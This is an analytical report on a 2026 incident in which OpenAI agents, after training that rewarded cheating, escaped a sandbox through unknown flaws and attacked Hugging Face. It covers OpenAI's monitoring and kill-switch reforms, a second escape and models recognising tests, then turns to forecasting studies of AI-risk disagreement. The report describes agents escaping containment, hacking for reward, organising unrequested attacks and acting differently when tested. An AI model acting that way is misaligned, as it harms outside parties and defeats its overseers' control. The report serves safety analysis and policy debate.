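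Klonick also wrote that the models escaped "because someone left the door open", which fits the later findings less well. The agents exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers, and hundreds of them organised a campaign nobody asked for. The charge of hype is also hard to test, since an honest account of a frightening event may use the same words as a self-serving one. Two facts count against it as a full explanation: Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, and OpenAI later delayed its own research at considerable cost.

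The incident only modestly supports Thickstun's point about defence. Zvi recounts that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their misuse filters blocked its requests. It then used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, which sped up the investigation after the attackers had already got in.

Klonick and Zvi diagnose the incident differently, but both complain that current rules barely cover what companies do with models before release, and both want companies to report incidents. Klonick also wants independent audits, liability for harm to outsiders and security standards for internal tests. None of these measures requires first deciding whether the models or the managers were mainly to blame.

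### New rules at OpenAI

OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem but soon broadened its response. It locked away the main model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI also suspended internal work on its next model, Astra, wherever the controls were too weak. In an update on 18 August, OpenAI said a significant number of tasks would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

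In training, it also now rewards agents for recognising that a task is broken and for asking or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. These changes address faults that the July agents showed but, as with the training against blackmail, good scores on tests for the same faults would prove little.

On 20 September a research model that was still in training got limited access to the internet through a weakness in the network's settings. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site ITHome. This second escape was much less serious, but it happened after two months of work on isolation. In November OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a combination of alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block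 dangerous actions, and monitoring.

OpenAI also began to borrow from older industries. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become safety cases like those Waymo uses. It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings behaviour that the previous one lacked, which is another instance of the problem of transfer.

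In November OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room, which can stop a research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job involving agents must now have an approved safety case, and that a model stops producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A person or monitor has to give that order first. OpenAI's August plans allowed monitors up to 30 minutes to raise an alert. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were supposed to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when more than two days passed between the first message on the main board and the break-in at Hugging Face, but a faster group of agents could do more damage in an hour.

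eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed for monitoring at about 20 per cent during development. Good results from monitoring may no longer hold if models' written reasoning becomes harder to follow. In December OpenAI proposed common safety checks for all leading developers, starting with how well people can monitor a model. According to the AI-assisted summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has not yet said what a model would have to do to pass.

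Other companies reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from tests and breached three companies, and Meta said one of its models had got into a real organisation's systems during an evaluation. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of lesser incidents across the major AI companies, and it wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents or at least review the findings.

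OpenAI took a step in that direction in November by inviting staff from four outside organisations to assess its safety work. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised them access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Outsiders would look in those messages for warnings like the one from late May. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them.

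### A warning shot

OpenAI and Soares both called the incident a warning shot, meaning an event that reveals a danger early enough, and with little enough harm, for people to act before something worse happens. OpenAI concluded that it should keep safeguards ahead of its models' abilities and slow down when necessary, while Soares concluded that developers should stop making models more capable.

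The limited damage can also make people less worried. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking the mild outcome as reassurance, comparing this to a patient who learns that he has cancer and feels relieved because the first symptom is only a cough. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody has seen how incidents of this kind develop, as doctors have with untreated cancer. The limited damage is some evidence that such incidents are not usually disastrous. But these agents were only trying to pass a test, so it is only weak evidence about agents with more harmful goals.

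Altman is the clearest example of someone who changed his position. He said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Alexander found this exasperating, since Altman had read the literature that predicted such events. Zvi, Soares and Klonick all saw the incident as what they had been warning about for years, and had little reason to revise their views.

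More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies soon signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to slow automated AI development. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. When Alexander wrote, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not signed. Soares thought the letter was too little, too late.

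The signatories asked for the ability to slow down together, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown. Alexander doubts that a company would achieve much by stopping alone, because its staff and funding would probably move to competitors. An agreement would also need a way for the United States and China to check each other's compliance.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress the day after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down their systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Klonick thinks a kill switch is the wrong remedy, and the timing of OpenAI's response supports her view. OpenAI began stopping the test on the day its alarm went off, about eight days after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. It did not know about the attack until then, so the duty to report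 incidents might prove more useful than the switch. A separate bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require safety cases, incident reports and audits.

In June, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a framework for the government to examine advanced models for up to a month before public release. Such a check would have missed the main model in this incident, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

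### Testing one remedy at a time

The incident settled two fairly narrow questions. First, AI agents can plan and carry out a long attack on an outside company without human direction, which both the victim's records and the investigators' transcripts support. Second, a sandbox like the one OpenAI was using is not enough by itself to contain such agents. People who disagree about nearly everything else accept both points, apart from a few who think the event was invented.

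They still disagree about the remedy because several things went wrong. Training had rewarded cheating, the sandbox had unknown flaws, the monitors were off, and an early warning did not reach its intended recipients. Correcting any one of these problems might have prevented the attack. Like the hypothetical fault in the earlier example, the incident made several rival explanations more likely at once. OpenAI has since worked on all of the problems at once, so a lack of further incidents will not show which change helped.

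OpenAI could learn more by repeating the test in a sealed copy of its systems and adding one measure at a time, as Sharma and colleagues did with Anthropic's filters. The hundredfold reduction from ChatGPT's instructions and software came from such a comparison. To test Zvi's view, OpenAI could put agents with the new training into a copy of the old sandbox, with no active safeguards, and see whether they stop when a task is impossible. If they still broke out, the new training would have failed. If they stopped, Zvi could reasonably ask whether they had recognised the test. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI acknowledged in December that capable models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently when they do.

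The most direct comparison would use the model that led the attack. OpenAI has encrypted that model and blocked even its own researchers from using it. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the researchers have to infer from transcripts what the model would have done under better safeguards.

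## Forecasting studies of whether new evidence narrows the dispute over AI risk

After the Hugging Face incident, Zvi, Soares and Klonick each found support for what they already believed. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier tried to measure how much near-term evidence would change people's minds about AI. It ran two studies, in 2022 and 2023, in which people who disagreed about the danger gave numerical forecasts and argued about them for weeks or months.

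Both studies concern the size of the risk, not how to respond to it. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent could still disagree about whether to pause, filter or contain. People who disagree about the probability may also favour the same response. One sceptic in the 2023 study saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity.

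### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the 2023 study, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to establish what evidence would bring their views closer. The researchers recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who feared one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about political events less than two years away. The concerned group were researchers in AI safety and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

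The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks in April and May, participants debated on a private forum and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well, but their forecasts had hardly moved. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 per cent.

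Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave as a reason that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so some of the small convergence came from the news rather than from the debate with the sceptics.

Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration on other subjects report more changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of them said that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent called it complicated. But some of those scholars had run new studies together, which forecasters cannot do for events in 2100.

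### What a crux is worth

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that events would answer by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the answer was to be "yes" and what they would forecast for 2100 if it were.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent and thinks a crux has a 20 per cent chance of a yes. She would lower her forecast to 6.2 per cent after a yes and raise it to 29.7 per cent after a no. These numbers have to average out to her present forecast:

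0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

If they averaged 15 per cent, she would be expecting to become less worried, and she should lower her forecast now.

The researchers value a crux by how much its answer should improve her forecast, using a scoring rule that rewards people for giving a high probability to what then happens. If her forecast moves from *p* to *q*, the expected improvement is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

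The move from 25 to 6.2 per cent is worth 0.123 on this scale, and the move from 25 to 29.7 per cent is worth 0.0057. Weighting them by their chances gives the value of the crux:

0.20 × 0.123 + 0.80 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.029

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.562 to her, so the crux is worth about 5 per cent as much as certainty. This is typical of the study's results. The median value of each person's most valuable question was 5.3 per cent of the value of certainty in the concerned group and 9.5 per cent among the sceptics.

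These percentages depend on the scoring rule, which gives far more weight to one large change than to several small ones. In percentage points, the crux in the example would move her forecast by 7.5 points on average, a fifth of the 37.5 points for an oracle. Near-term evidence looks more informative on that measure, though still far from decisive.

### Why the gap would barely close

The most promising crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The evaluators would have to see these abilities in real conditions or a close simulation. METR later helped to investigate the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which bears on some of these abilities, but a yes requires a finding on all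 three.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect of this crux on all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The table gives the forecasts of the median pair.

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the study | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| After a yes | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| After a no | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

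A yes would drive this pair further apart, because the sceptic would hardly react to it. The crux narrows the gap only because a no is more likely. The researchers combined the pair's estimates into a 22 per cent chance of a yes and expected the gap to shrink from 22.7 to 21.5 points. (A plain weighted average of the last two gaps gives 21.7. They seem to have applied the percentage from their scoring rule to the original gap.)

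Even this small narrowing depends on whose estimate one uses. The concerned participant gave a yes a 31.5 per cent chance, which leaves the average gap after 2030 unchanged at 22.7 points. The sceptic gave it 15 per cent, which reduces the average gap to 20.9 points. He could therefore expect her to move towards him, but she could not expect to move in either direction, because a forecaster who knows which way new evidence will change her estimate should already have changed it.

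The Forecasting Research Institute thinks no single question is likely to close much of a large gap between risk estimates, because if one could, people would already disagree less. The argument has exceptions. In an invented example from the full report, Alice puts the risk at 1 per cent and Bob at 40 per cent, but they agree that catastrophe is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the transformation will happen, so by 2030 the outcome will settle almost all of their disagreement.

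The participants also disagreed about what the evidence would mean. If evaluators found dangerous abilities in AI systems, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1 per cent, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25 per cent. Some of the concerned group thought such a finding would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others in that group found it reassuring, because evaluators would have caught the problem in time.

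A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent also cannot consistently see more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it at 1 per cent or higher, because the probability-weighted average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1 per cent.

The groups also disagreed less about whether AI would do serious harm than about when. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy. But the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045 and the median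 sceptic in 2450, a date so distant that events up to 2030 can do little to test the forecast.

### Whose change of mind would count

The next table gives each group's median estimate of how likely some of the cruxes were, and its median forecast of catastrophe if they happened. For comparison, the groups' initial forecasts were 25 and 0.1 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
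|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find all three dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
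| Top superforecasters think technology able to kill everyone is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

The groups' most valuable cruxes differed because the groups doubted different things. The concerned group mostly assumed that a very capable AI could destroy humanity, so they wanted to know whether anyone could control it. Many sceptics thought that any AI would find it extremely hard to kill everybody, so a new weapon might change their forecasts but a theory of alignment would not. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see an AI do something dangerous.

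Some much-discussed events, including faster American economic growth and a law requiring tests before release, had no informational value for the median member of either group. The same was true of four published demonstrations of AI models pursuing goals such as self-preservation. Some participants thought such results were too easy to produce to be surprising.

For each group, the most valuable question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably reasoned that a careful colleague who changed his mind must have seen something convincing, and were not simply promising to follow their peers. This makes sense because an ordinary crux covers one event, while a colleague's new opinion can reflect everything that has happened by then, including things nobody thought to ask about in 2023.

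Of nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not change their forecasts whatever the answer. The study's researchers calculated that this question would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10 per cent. A person's change of mind counts as extra evidence only if they reached it independently. If every sceptic waits for other sceptics to become worried, the group could take a long time to respond to evidence that would have persuaded each of them alone.

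### How well people predict their own reactions

All these values depend on people's predictions of what they would think in the future, and some of their answers were unstable. The researchers asked twice about a pair of AI disasters, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second larger. The concerned participants' median forecast after such disasters was 37 per cent when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17 per cent when they spent about an hour, which was lower than their forecast if the disasters never happened. One participant gave 90 per cent and another gave 6 per cent.

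The concerned group also tended to say that particular new policies would not affect their forecasts much. Yet the three who cited the response to GPT-4 lowered their forecasts after a few weeks of political attention. Real events may change people's minds more than the study suggests, though three people is a very small sample.

The researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly. The sceptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the earlier study, and the researchers expected everyone in the concerned group to put the probability of catastrophe above 10 per cent. The gap between the groups therefore does not show how divided the whole field is. The sample was also too small to rank many of the cruxes reliably, so the finding that no crux came close to closing the gap is more secure than the ranking.

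### The 2022 tournament

The sceptics came from a larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, whom Hadshar divides into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They had incentives to be accurate and to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

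Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

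A more charitable explanation also fits. Someone who believes that AI becomes dangerous only once it far surpasses people should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. OpenAI and Zvi similarly disagree about whether experience with present systems applies to stronger ones, and neither is necessarily reasoning badly.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI achievements. Three are scores on standard tests of AI models, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

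| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. These likelihood ratios multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better if the outcomes were independent. But a general speed-up in AI would raise all four scores at once, so the true combined ratio is a good deal lower.

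The ratio also describes forecasts of progress, and reveals little about forecasts of danger. The 2023 participants had considered an even more impressive feat, an AI system solving one of several famous open problems in mathematics. If that happened, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant would have lowered theirs from 25 to 20 per cent.

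### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts overestimated its progress by more. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology.

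The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their forecasts of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither the superforecasters' poor forecasts of mathematics scores nor their general record shows whether they are too relaxed about extinction or the experts are alarmist.

The test was weak, however. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A simple rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster, which makes skill hard to detect. With 169 people, researchers cannot distinguish a correlation below about 0.15 from zero. If only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting skill (an invented figure), a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, and the study could easily miss it. Only some of the 38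 questions were about AI, and someone who forecasts bioweapons well may have no special insight into AI.

More questions resolve in 2030, but one answer to a question may be more informative than the other. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance, and experts 9 per cent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. A yes would therefore be nine times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters', while a no would be only about 1.09 times as probable on the superforecasters' view as on the experts'.

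The cruxes from 2023 also resolve that year. Rosenberg and colleagues could then ask the same 22 people for new forecasts and compare them with how each person had said these outcomes would change their view. Participants who updated as they had predicted would show that they can say in advance what would change their minds. If they instead found reasons not to update, agreeing on a crux beforehand would be less useful than it seems.
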